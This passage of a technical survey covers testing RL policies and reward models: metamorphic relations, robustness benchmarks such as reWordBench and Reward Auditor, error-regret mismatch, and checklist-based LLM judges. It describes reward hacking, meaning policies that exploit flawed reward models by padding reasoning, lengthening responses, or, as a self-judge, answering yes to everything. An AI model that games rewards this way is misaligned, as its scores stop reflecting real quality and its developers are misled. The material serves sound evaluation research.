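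The tolerance is harder to set. The same model can produce slightly different paths on identical inputs, so a very strict tolerance flags harmless variation and a loose one misses real faults. A tester can estimate the normal variation by repeating the unchanged test several times, as Fluri and colleagues did with identical questions. But even a large difference may be harmless, since an arm can reach an apple equally well from the left or the right. Valle and colleagues compared 9,320 pairs of runs across five models. They recommend choosing tolerances carefully and combining several relations with a separate check that the robot completed its task.

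### Tools that apply metamorphic relations

Much of the work in these tests involves putting a simulator into a chosen state, changing it slightly and recording what happens. Gimitest, an open-source tool by Gross and colleagues, handles this for simulators that use the common Gymnasium and PettingZoo interfaces. It wraps the simulator's functions for starting a new run and carrying out one action, so the tester's code can run before and after each call. This code can change the state, check a relation or alter what the policy observes, without edits to the simulator.

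Gross and colleagues demonstrated Eniser and colleagues' method on a policy that balances a pole on a moving cart. They made states easier by bringing the pole closer to vertical, and found over 100 cases where the policy balanced the pole from the harder start but dropped it from the easier one.

This relaxation is safe only if the pole is nearly at rest. Suppose the pole leans to the left but is swinging quickly to the right. If it starts closer to vertical at the same speed, it may swing past the top and fall on the other side, so the state that was supposed to be easier is harder. Gimitest can't detect this problem because the tester supplies the relation. It also can't run tests in parallel yet, and its developers have not studied how it works with separate simulators such as CARLA, which is used for self-driving cars.

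Rule-guided evaluation doesn't rely on the metamorphic relation being right. In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) first use a learning algorithm to find simple rules that describe a policy's behavior. One rule for a Pac-Man policy was to avoid going north if there is a wall and no food to the north. They then use a metamorphic relation, in this case rotation, to extend the rule to east, south and west. Finally, they force the policy to follow the extended rules and measure its reward. If the reward rises significantly, the policy had learned a good habit in one situation but wasn't applying it in the others.

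A bad relation produces rules that don't help, and this usually shows in the reward. But the method needs a trustworthy reward and many runs, 250 for each set of rules in Pac-Man and 100 in the driving tasks.

In six Pac-Man levels, 8% to 16% of the rule sets revealed a weakness, compared with at most 4% of randomly generated ones. In three of five driving tasks, however, random rules revealed more weaknesses than the extended ones. Tappler and colleagues suggest that their relations may not have suited those tasks. In one of the three, only 5% of the extended rule sets raised the reward significantly. The significance threshold was also 5%, so luck could explain much of that result.

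The larger improvements are harder to attribute to luck. In another driving task, enforcing the best combination of rules raised the average reward from 48.1 to 193.8, while training the policy for twice as long raised it only to 74.3. The policy with the rules added is a better policy, so the original was suboptimal, even though nobody knows the optimal one.

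## Testing a reward model

A language model's reward usually comes from a reward model, so testers have to check that model before they can trust the reward.

Only the differences between a reward model's scores matter, so its correctness invariant is that, for every prompt, the better of two responses gets the higher score. This has to hold even for responses nobody has written yet, because developers use the scores to search for good responses, and the search selects whichever responses score high.

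The simplest search is best-of-N sampling, in which a policy generates N responses to a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose a reward model ranks everything correctly except for one bad kind of response, which makes up 1% of the policy's output and scores above all the rest. This reward model ranks about 98% of random pairs of responses correctly. But best-of-16 returns a bad response for 15% of prompts, and best-of-64 for 47%.

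Reinforcement learning can make the bad response even more common, because it changes the policy itself. The sizes of the score differences then also matter, because training trades off gains on one prompt against losses on another.

### Changing a response without changing its merit

Some of the easiest tests to write use metamorphic relations. The tester changes the text in a way that shouldn't affect which response is better, then checks whether the scores or the ranking shift. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 such changes to RewardBench, a standard test set in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse response.

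Some of the changes use fixed templates, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Others imitate everyday noise by adding typing errors, paraphrasing the text or converting it to synthetic speech and back. A few are specific to one subject. For example, a program renames the variables in Python code and removes unnecessary spaces without changing what the code does.

Wrapping a response in quotation marks makes it look slightly worse, so a reward model may be justified in giving it a lower score. Wu and colleagues therefore apply most changes to both responses in a pair and check only whether the ranking stays the same. Their main measure is the fall in ranking accuracy, the share of pairs where the better response gets the higher score.

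The tests covered ten reward models that did well on RewardBench. Accuracy fell substantially across models and changes, often to below chance. The model that had been the most accurate of the seven ordinary scoring models lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes, so a developer who chose by RewardBench score might have chosen the wrong one.

RewardBench's mathematics problems can mislead because the better response always gives its final answer in a LaTeX box, and the worse one always gives it under an "Answer" heading. A reward model that always preferred the boxed answer would score 100% on these problems without checking any mathematics. Swapping the two formats could reduce accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

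Some failures may be false alarms. Deleting a random word can remove a "not" and reverse a sentence's meaning. One coding test adds the comment "# bad" after each line of the better program and "# good" after each line of the worse one. The code runs as before, but someone maintaining it could reasonably object to the misleading comments. A milder version avoids this problem by adding "# bad" to both programs.

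Testers also learn little about the worst case from a fixed list of changes. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a search that finds the words with the most influence on each score, has a language model replace them with similar ones, and repeats this until the ranking flips. By the paper's definition, a flip counts only if people would still prefer the same response after the change. Someone has to check this, because many small edits can together change the tone.

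### A smaller fall in accuracy can hide a worse model

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to be more robust. They added a penalty to the usual training loss whenever a response $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde y$ received different scores:

$$\alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2, \qquad \alpha = 10.$$

The table compares this model with one trained in the standard way. "Changed" is the accuracy averaged over the reWordBench changes.

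| Category | Standard, original | Standard, changed | With penalty, original | With penalty, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty reduced the drop in accuracy in every category, and it helped with changes quite unlike paraphrasing. In the safety category, though, the standard model was more accurate before and after the changes, and its accuracy dropped more only because it started higher. A tester who compared only the drops would have picked the worse model for safety.

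### A statistical test for lost confidence

Ranking accuracy changes only when the reward model's ranking of a pair reverses. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a more sensitive measure, the model's confidence in the better response. This is the probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the better response and $y_l$ the worse one. The paper computes this probability for each pair before and after a change and tests whether the average fall is larger than chance would explain.

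Here is the calculation on six invented pairs.

| Pair | Confidence before | Confidence after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.62 | −0.02 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.12 |

All the confidences stay above 0.5, so ranking accuracy is 100% before and after. The average fall is 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.077. Dividing the average by the standard deviation gives an effect size of about 1.3, and multiplying that by $\sqrt{6}$ gives a test statistic $t$ of about 3.2.

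The test assumes that if the change does no systematic harm, a fall of any given size is as likely as a rise of the same size. We can therefore try all $2^6 = 64$ patterns of signs for the six numbers and count how many give a result at least as extreme as the real one. We only need to compare sums, because flipping signs doesn't alter the squares of the numbers, so $t$ is larger exactly when the sum is larger. Only two patterns give a sum at least as large as the real sum of 0.60, the real pattern and the one where all six numbers are positive, so the p-value is 2/64, or about 0.03. With only four pairs, the p-value could never be below 1/16, so no result would pass the usual 5% threshold.

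Real test sets have too many patterns to list. Zang and colleagues draw $B$ random patterns, count the number $c$ that do at least as well as the real data, and use

$$p = \frac{c+1}{B+1}.$$

If 31 of 999 random patterns reach the real value, $p = 32/1000 = 0.032$. With enough pairs, even a trivial fall becomes statistically significant, so the test rejects a model only if the effect size also exceeds a margin that the tester chooses.

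Running many tests also makes false alarms more likely. A sound model has about a 40% chance of failing at least one of ten independent tests at the 5% level. Zang and colleagues therefore adapt the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sets stricter thresholds when few tests give small p-values. This limits the expected share of false alarms among reported faults.

They tested 26 reward models with five changes to the prompt and five to the responses. On chat prompts, confidence fell significantly under at least one change in all but four models. Translating the responses into another language significantly reduced confidence in 22 models, and replacing words with synonyms did so in 20. The model with the highest published score on a newer benchmark, RewardBench 2, had significant falls in confidence under six of the ten changes.

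A fall in confidence is weaker evidence of a fault than a flipped ranking. If a change halves every score difference, a confidence of 0.88 becomes 0.73, but the order stays the same. Some falls may even be correct, because translation can blur the difference between a good response and a slightly better one, which should lower the reward model's confidence.

### Inflated scores and lost signal

Process reward models score each step of a chain of reasoning instead of only the final response, and developers use them to train language models on mathematics. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested five of these models on 4,687 chains of reasoning, about half of which were meant to contain an error. They padded chains with steps that restate earlier ones, reordered steps that don't depend on each other, or added phrases such as "clearly". None of these changes should affect whether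 the answer is correct.

They measured two effects. Reward inflation means that the altered chain gets a higher score, and they report the share of chains whose score rises by more than 10%. Loss of correlation means that the scores say less about which chains are correct. If $S$ is the score before the change, $S'$ the score after it, and $Y$ is 1 for a correct chain and 0 for an incorrect one, the loss is

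$$\Delta\rho = \rho(S, Y) - \rho(S', Y),$$

where $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation coefficient.

Either effect can occur without the other. Suppose two correct chains score 0.8 and 0.7 and two incorrect ones score 0.4 and 0.3. Adding 0.1 to every score leaves the correlation between score and correctness at 0.97. Swapping the 0.7 and the 0.4 leaves the average score the same but reduces the correlation to 0.24.

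Padding can raise a score by simple arithmetic. If the score of a chain is the average over its steps, then adding $m$ steps to a chain of $k$ steps changes it by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar r_{\text{new}} - \bar r),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score of the original steps and $\bar r_{\text{new}}$ that of the added ones. Four steps that average 0.6, followed by four restatements that average 0.9, bring the chain to 0.75. A policy trained on such scores can earn more by repeating itself.

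| Model | Correlation before | Loss from padding | Loss from reordering | Inflated by padding | Inflated by reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 22.4% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 47.6% | 21.5% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 11.8% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 38.8% | 15.1% |
| RLHFlow-PRM | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 1.9% | 1.4% |

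The models have different weaknesses, so a tester who tried only padding would underestimate the problems with Skywork's model. Phrases such as "clearly" had little effect on correlation for any of the models. Adding neutral filler to the chains lowered Math-Shepherd's correlation by only 0.012, so extra length alone doesn't explain its losses.

The reordering results are less certain than the padding results. Three annotators checked a sample of 500 altered chains and judged 11.3% of the reordered ones invalid, compared with 3.6% of the padded ones. Shihab and colleagues excluded the chains flagged as invalid, but the annotators had checked only the sample, so some of the measured loss may come from chains whose reasoning no longer made sense.

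### A constant score passes every invariance test

The scores from RLHFlow's model were only weakly correlated with correctness before the changes, so the correlation could not fall much. This makes the model look by far the most robust in the table. Math-Shepherd's correlation is still 0.229 after reordering, twice that of RLHFlow's model.

The extreme case is a reward model that gives every response the same score, which is as useless for training as a reward of zero everywhere. In reWordBench, its ranking accuracy can't fall, because no change to the text affects any score. Under Reward Auditor, its confidence is 0.5 before and after every change, so every difference is zero. In EST-PRM, no score ever rises. Correlation isn't defined when the scores don't vary, but adding a little random noise would give a correlation near zero, which couldn't fall much.

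Wu and colleagues also write that a robustness measure needs a quality measure beside it. At a minimum, a tester should report accuracy or correlation after the change, as well as how far it fell. As in the case of the robot arm that never moves, the test battery also needs cases where the output has to change.

### Tests where the score has to change

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. In most categories, each prompt comes with one right response and three wrong ones. The reward model must score the right one highest, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time.

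The difficult part of testing a reward model is knowing which response is right. For precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", a short program can check each response. For mathematics, the researchers compared many generated answers and then checked every example by hand. For factual accuracy, they kept a label only if two language models agreed on it, so errors that both models make can remain.

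A category called Ties tests for both kinds of mistake at once. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers, and a good reward model should score them all about equally and well above any wrong answer. A model that gives "red" 5.1, "green" 4.9 and "black" 2.0 does well, because the right answers differ by only 0.2 and both are far above the wrong one. If the scores are 8, 3 and 2, both right answers still beat the wrong one, but the gap between "red" and "green" is larger than the gap between "green" and "black". Training on such scores would teach a policy to say "red" every time. A model that gives every answer the same score also fails, because it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

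Another way to get these tests is to write the worse response deliberately. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) does this to produce training data. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance, then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them. The direction of the rewrite determines which answer is labeled better, so nobody has to judge how good the original was.

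Rewriting an answer to change one quality often changes others too. A clearer answer may also be longer, and a reward model could learn to favour length. Srivastava and colleagues counter this by pairing the same two answers with an unrelated question and labelling them a tie. Neither answers the new question, so the longer one should not score higher.

The training loss for tied pairs is lowest when the two scores are equal, so a model could minimize it by giving every answer the same score. The loss for the rewritten pairs prevents this, because it falls as the better answer's score rises above the worse one's. With one base model, this training reached 87.8% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 82.5% for an earlier method of robust training, and did better on 21 of 23 reWordBench changes. Models trained on the rewritten pairs without the ties were less robust. Results were worse in some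 settings, including by up to 3.3 points on hard chat questions.

A tester can use the same recipe to write tests, for example by inserting one factual error into a good answer and checking that its score falls. If the developer has already trained the reward model on such pairs, the tester should use different qualities or a different rewriting model. Otherwise, a pass may only show that the reward model has learned to recognise the rewriter's style.

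### How a small average error can ruin a policy

Even if a reward model does well on both kinds of test, a policy trained on it may behave badly, as an example with one prompt and three possible responses shows.

| Response | Share of test data | True reward | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear answer | 60% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Vague answer | 39% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Harmful answer in an unusual style | 1% | 0.0 | 1.2 |

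The reward model is exactly right on 99% of the data, and its average error is $0.01 \times 1.2 = 0.012$. But the policy that maximises the learned score always gives the harmful answer, the worst possible choice. Lukas Fluri (2025) calls this combination of low error and high regret an error-regret mismatch.

An average error below 0.01 guarantees that the policy won't choose the harmful answer. The policy can choose that answer only if its learned score is at least as high as the clear answer's, so the errors on the two answers must add up to at least 1. The average error is smallest when all of that error is on the harmful answer, which has a weight of only 1%, making the average 0.01. If the harmful answer made up one in 10,000 responses, the average error would have to be below 0.0001.

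The paper proves a general version. Let $D(s,a)$ be the share of the data with action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average error as a fraction of the range of true rewards. Regret here runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. If every action in every state has some share of the data, regret is guaranteed to stay below $L$ whenever

$$\varepsilon \;<\; \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt 2}\cdot\frac{\text{range of policy values}}{\text{range of rewards}}\cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a)\cdot L.$$

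The rarest combination of state and action limits the guarantee. With a million combinations, the rarest has at most a millionth of the data. The discount factor and the two ranges together contribute a factor of at most 1, so a guarantee of $L = 0.1$ needs an average error below about 0.00000007. A language model has vastly more than a million possible responses. The researchers also show that the bound can't be improved by more than a factor of $\sqrt 2$.

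Testers, however, usually fix an acceptable error in advance, and many realistic datasets are then unsafe. If the actions of some bad policy together make up less than $\varepsilon$ of the data, some reward model with an average error of at most $\varepsilon$ makes that policy optimal. This model overrates those actions and matches the true reward everywhere else, as in the table.

Collecting better data doesn't always help. Suppose the acceptable error is 1% and there are 100 styles in which a chatbot could give harmful answers, such as different languages or, in Lukas Fluri's example, a cat emoji in place of every space. The styles' shares of the data can't add up to more than 100%, so at least one style makes up 1% or less. Whatever data the developer collects, a reward model can overrate harmful answers in that style and still be within the acceptable error.

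Developers often add a penalty that keeps the trained policy close to the original one. Under this penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the learned score and $\lambda$ is the penalty's strength, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the shares in the table are also the original policy's probabilities and $\lambda = 0.1$. The harmful answer then rises from 1% to about 11%, far less than without the penalty, and the average true reward improves from 0.83 to 0.89. But if the learned score for the harmful answer is 2.0 instead of 1.2, its share reaches 99.7%, while the average error is still only 0.02. The paper proves that this can happen under the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback whenever, for every prompt, the original policy gives some bad response a low enough probability.

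These worst-case results show that a bad reward model with a low average error exists, but not that ordinary training would produce it. The paper's summary notes this limit and leaves open how many failures in practice have this cause. The practical lesson for testers is to look beyond randomly chosen responses, and in particular to have people check the highest-scoring responses that a policy produces during training.

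### Measuring the distance between reward functions

If the true reward is known, a tester can compare the learned reward with it. Subtracting one from the other is misleading because very different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. So does potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to $s'$, for any function $\Phi$ of the state. Over a whole run, these additions cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state.

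EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) measures the distance between two reward functions by removing the effect of shaping and then computing their correlation $\rho$. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. The distance depends on how the tester weights the situations. In the example with three responses, shaping plays no part. Weighting the responses by their share of the data gives $\rho = 0.83$ and a distance of 0.29, which looks reassuring because the harmful answer gets very little weight. Weighting them equally gives $\rho = -0.43$ and a distance of 0.85.

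STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances designed to avoid this weakness. These distances also remove shaping, then scale both rewards to a standard size before comparing them. A small STARC distance is guaranteed to limit the worst-case regret.

Both methods need the true reward, which is available in a simulated task but not for a chatbot. Researchers often treat a larger reward model's scores as the true reward instead. The distance then measures agreement with the larger model, including its mistakes. A tester can also compute the distance between two versions of a reward model without the true reward, but this shows only how much they differ, not which is better.

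### How well benchmarks predict the trained policy

Without the true reward, developers mostly choose a reward model by its benchmark score. Whether this works depends on what they use the model for. Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on RewardBench 2 and used each to pick the best of 16 responses to questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects. The correlation between the benchmark score and the quality of the chosen responses was 0.87.

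The benchmark was much less informative about reinforcement learning. The researchers trained policies with 17 of the reward models. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy because they were built on a different base model from the one being trained. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of using that reward model directly.

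Earlier results were also discouraging. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's performance. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models of the time, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with results after training.

The choice of prompts explains part of the gap. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) used another reward model as the true reward and measured how much policies improved on it during training. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with this improvement, while accuracy on prompts like those used in training predicted it better. A developer can therefore build test pairs from the training prompts. Tailored tests may help in other settings too. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models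 respect individual users' preferences, reports a much higher correlation with the resulting policies' performance than other benchmarks have.

A reward model can also get the right answer for the wrong reason. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out a rationale before choosing a response. On one test set, the accuracy of their choices correlated at 0.37 with results after training, while a score that also considered whether the rationale was sound correlated at 0.95. Accuracy ranged only from 73% to 76%, and such a narrow range can weaken a correlation, so the comparison may understate how informative accuracy is in general.

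Policies also exploit weaknesses that accuracy doesn't measure. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a reward model with 7 billion parameters led the policy to write longer and longer responses, while one with 72 billion kept their length much more stable. The paper concludes that RewardBench is useful, but that how easily a policy can exploit the reward model in this way matters more for the final result.

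Zang and colleagues tested whether invariance tests predict such problems. They took five reward models that had done well in their audit and five that had done badly, and trained two policies with each, one on ordinary text and one on text with the audited changes. The worse a reward model had done in the audit, the more often the policy trained on changed text lost to the other one, with a rank correlation of −0.88. However, there were only ten models, and choosing them from the two extremes tends to strengthen a correlation. Like the audit, the comparison would also miss a reward model that gives every response the same score. Neither policy would learn anything from it, so the two would draw and the reward model would look perfectly robust.

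Even a well-chosen test gives only one number, but a policy's quality changes during training. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual pattern, in which the learned score keeps rising while the true reward improves for a time and then often declines. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), for example, compared an off-the-shelf reward model that reasons before answering with a version trained further for the task. The policy trained with the further-trained version peaked at a rating of 803, higher than the other policy ever reached. By step 460 it had dropped to 501, below the other policy's 542.

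## Splitting response quality into yes-or-no checks

A reward model gives each response a single score, which doesn't show what is wrong with a bad response. A tester can instead split the judgement into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response keeps to the requested length, and have a second language model, known as the judge, answer them one at a time. The judge then serves as the oracle for a set of narrow tests.

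*LMUNIT* (Saad-Falcon, Vivek et al., 2024) calls such questions natural language unit tests. The method is to write the tests, score the response on each, and combine the scores. In one example, a user wants a sentence about a new technology to be more active and interesting without changing its meaning. The tests check whether the new sentence is more engaging, keeps the meaning and uses the active voice. A model trained to score responses reads the request, the response and one test at a time, and gives a score from 1 to 5. The response called the technology "innovative" and added that it had "revolutionized" industries. It scored 4.53 for active voice and 3.27 for engaging language, but only 1.09 for keeping the meaning.

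The plain average of these scores is 2.96, near the middle of the scale, even though the response did the one thing the user had ruled out. The overall verdict therefore depends heavily on how the tester combines the scores.

### When an average hides a dangerous answer

Suppose a user asks how to remove bathroom mould with bleach, in exactly three numbered steps and under 80 words, with a list of tools and a reminder to open a window. The tester writes one check for each of these requirements and one for safety. The dangerous answer below tells the reader to mix vinegar into the bleach, which releases toxic chlorine gas. The incomplete answer has only two steps and no list of tools.

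| Check | Good answer | Dangerous answer | Incomplete answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there exactly three numbered steps? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is it under 80 words? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it list the tools? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it mention opening a window? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is it safe to follow? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Share of checks passed | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

With equal weights, the dangerous answer scores higher than the harmless one. If the safety check has a weight of $w$ and the others have a weight of 1, the dangerous answer scores $4/(4+w)$ and the harmless one scores $(2+w)/(4+w)$, so the harmless answer wins once $w$ exceeds 2. But the weight needed depends on the list of checks. If a dangerous answer passes 19 ordinary checks and a harmless one passes five, $w$ has to exceed 14.

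Another option is to give a response 1 if it passes every check and 0 otherwise. The dangerous answer and the incomplete one then both score 0. To keep partial credit, a tester can multiply the share of passed checks by the result of the safety check (1 or 0). The dangerous answer still scores 0, but the incomplete one scores 0.6, and the answer that passes every check scores 1. Multiplying suits the few failures that nothing else in a response can make up for.

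Weights can also be learned from data, as Saad-Falcon and colleagues did by searching for the weights that best reproduced human preferences between pairs of responses. With eight general tests and equal weights, their model matched 91.0% of the preferences in a held-out half of RewardBench. Learned weights raised this to 92.2%, and separate weights for each section of the benchmark raised it to 93.4%. Weights fitted this way don't protect against rare dangers, because a check that matters in one pair out of a thousand hardly affects overall agreement.

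### Using the share of passed checks as a reward

Developers can also train a policy on the combined score. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Cohere did this with 56,339 instructions in *Soft-SVeRL*. Before training, they used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to turn each instruction into a numbered list of yes-or-no questions. They told it to cover everything essential to a completely correct response, leave out anything merely desirable, and put the most important questions first. Most lists had five to eight questions, and the lists didn't change during training.

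During training, the judge receives the instruction, a response and one question, and answers yes or no. The reward is the share of yes answers. The paper also describes a version in which a response that passes every check earns 1, and any other response earns its share multiplied by a discount $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the three answers about mould would earn 1, 0.4 and 0.3. This widens the gap between a good answer and a nearly good one, but the dangerous answer still scores higher than the incomplete one.

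The researchers tested the policy, a small model called Command R7B, on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that an ordinary program can check. The policy therefore couldn't score well merely by giving responses the judge rated highly. Its score started at 73.9% and rose to 84.2% after training with a 20-billion-parameter judge, or 85.0% with a 120-billion-parameter one. Training on the exact rules instead of a judge's answers gave 88.9%.

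Splitting the judgement helped only with the smaller judge. With that judge, the policy reached 84.2% using the checklist and 80.8% using one yes-or-no verdict on the whole response. With the larger judge, the single verdict did slightly better, at 85.6% compared with 85.0% for the checklist.

Two effects pull in opposite directions here. Averaging several verdicts reduces noise, but partial credit rewards responses that are wrong. Dash and colleagues work out when the checklist gives a training signal closer to the ideal one, which is 1 for a fully correct response and 0 for any other. Let $p'$ be the share of satisfied requirements that the judge accepts and $q'$ the share of unmet ones that it rejects. Let $q$ be the share of incorrect responses that it rejects when judging them whole. If an incorrect response meets a share $\Delta$ of its $K$ requirements and the judge's errors are independent,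 the checklist is at least as good whenever

$$\big(1-q' + (p'+q'-1)\,\Delta\big)^2 + \frac{1}{4K} \;\le\; 1-q.$$

The left side grows with $\Delta$, so nearly correct responses are the hardest case. In the researchers' measurements, the smaller judge accepted 87% of satisfied requirements and rejected 72% of unmet ones. When it judged whole responses, it accepted 48% of correct ones and rejected 66% of incorrect ones. For a list of five checks, these rates imply the following average squared errors relative to the ideal signal.

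| Requirements actually met | One verdict on the whole response | Share of five checks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The checklist is far better at recognising a correct response but worse at penalising one with a single fault. The large error in the middle row does less harm than its size suggests, because the training algorithm compares responses to the same prompt. Correct responses get an average reward of 0.87 and those with a single fault get 0.76, so the correct one still tends to score higher.

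The 48% may also make single verdicts look worse than they are. In an example from Dash and colleagues, a user requests two science fiction books. A judge of the whole response may reject *1984* as political fiction, while the labeling rules only count the items and check the closing phrase.

The benefit of averaging also shrinks if the judge's errors go together. If one verdict has variance $v$ and the errors on different checks have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average is

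$$\frac{v}{K}\,\big(1 + (K-1)\rho\big).$$

Five independent checks reduce the variance to 20% of $v$. Five checks with $\rho = 0.5$ reduce it only to 60%, and adding more checks cannot bring it below 50%.

Dash and colleagues also used the policy as its own judge. Without safeguards, the shared network drifted towards answering yes to everything. Its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps, while its measured reward rose. Training the judge on labelled examples and penalising yes answers on failed responses prevented this, and the best version scored 77.0%.

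### How often judges are wrong about a single check

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 3,486 individual checks of whether a response follows an instruction. It included only checks on which four models had disagreed when they were given the whole list at once. The four models then considered each check separately. If they agreed this time, the check went into the easy set. If they still disagreed, it went into the hard set, but only if two stronger models agreed on the answer.

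Accuracy is the average of the accuracy on satisfied checks and on unsatisfied ones, so guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o scored 84.4% on the easy set and 56.0% on the hard one. OpenAI's o3 had the best score on the hard set, 84.8%, but it was one of the two models that had supplied the answers. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.0%. These figures overstate how often the models would err on an ordinary checklist, because Pan and colleagues discarded the checks on which all four models agreed immediately. The labels are also imperfect, since people agreed with 85% of them in a sample.

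Newer judges still make many errors on more ordinary checks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three fast models from 2026 with human labels on chemistry answers and health advice. The models were right about 70% to 80% of the time. If a judge is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all five checks right on only about a third of responses.

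A second judge can repeat the first judge's mistakes, which limits how much it helps. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a cheaper model that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. When Jev was wrong and most confident, the other judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. These figures compare different judges on the same check, so they don't measure the correlation $\rho$ in the formula above, which concerns one judge on different checks. A tester has to measure $\rho$ separately on responses that people have labelled.

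Errors matter most on essential checks. Even if failing the safety check sets the score to zero, a judge that misses 28% of unmet requirements would still give the dangerous answer about mould a perfect score 28% of the time. Essential checks therefore need a more reliable grader, such as a person. For word counts, formats and the order of items, a short program is more reliable than any judge. GPT-4o judged the order of items correctly only 61.3% of the time.

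The way the tester presents the checks to the judge also matters. GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% when it answered each check in a separate request and 70.4% when it answered the whole list at once, giving its reasons in both cases. Judges also differ in strictness. For one set of responses, the share of passed checks ranged from 55% to 80% depending on the judge. Separate requests with reasoning narrowed the range to 62–74%, which is still too wide to compare scores from different judges.

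A tester can measure a judge's errors before relying on it. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) provides 2,458 human-labeled checks for this purpose, taken from research reports and the work of coding agents.

### Who writes the checks, and how many to write

In Dash and colleagues' experiments, who wrote the checklist mattered about as much as the judge. After 200 training steps with the smaller judge, policies scored 75.1% on IFEval with checklists written by the untrained policy, 82.4% with checklists by DeepSeek-R1, and 85.9% with the true requirements, which are normally unavailable. Switching to the larger judge raised the score with DeepSeek-R1's checklists only to 84.0%.

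Some bad checks are easy to recognise. If a user asks for three bullet points about Paris, "Is the response engaging?" adds a requirement that the user never made. "Does the response mention Paris and use three bullet points?" combines two requirements, so a failure doesn't show which one the response missed. To find out whether the checks or the judge causes most errors, a tester can run the same judge with no checks, with checks the judge wrote and with checks people wrote, as *RubricBench* (2026) does.

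No checklist length or style has proved best in general. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of generating checklists with eight judges, including lists half and 1.5 times the standard length. The best choice varied with the judge and the task.

They also removed items one at a time from checklists that had made a judge agree less with people. For about 40% of the items, removal improved agreement, though usually only slightly. Yet when the researchers read a sample of these items, they considered over 85% usable. The people who gave the original ratings may have overlooked requirements that the checklists covered, so low agreement with people doesn't always mean that a check is bad.

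Longer lists can also count the same point several times. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a program might split one sentence about the Hong Kong singer and actor Aaron Kwok into seven facts, including that he is a singer, a Hong Kong singer, a renowned Hong Kong singer, and a renowned Hong Kong singer and actor. If he weren't a singer, four of the seven checks would fail. Overlapping checks implicitly give the shared point extra weight, so a tester should merge them before choosing any other weights.

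### Whether split judgements agree better with people

A judge's overall ratings are often unreliable. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) asked judges to rate the same responses ten times each, and at least one rating in five differed from the most common one. Ties were also frequent, and on a scale of 1 to 5, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave the response that people preferred a strictly higher rating only 50.1% of the time.

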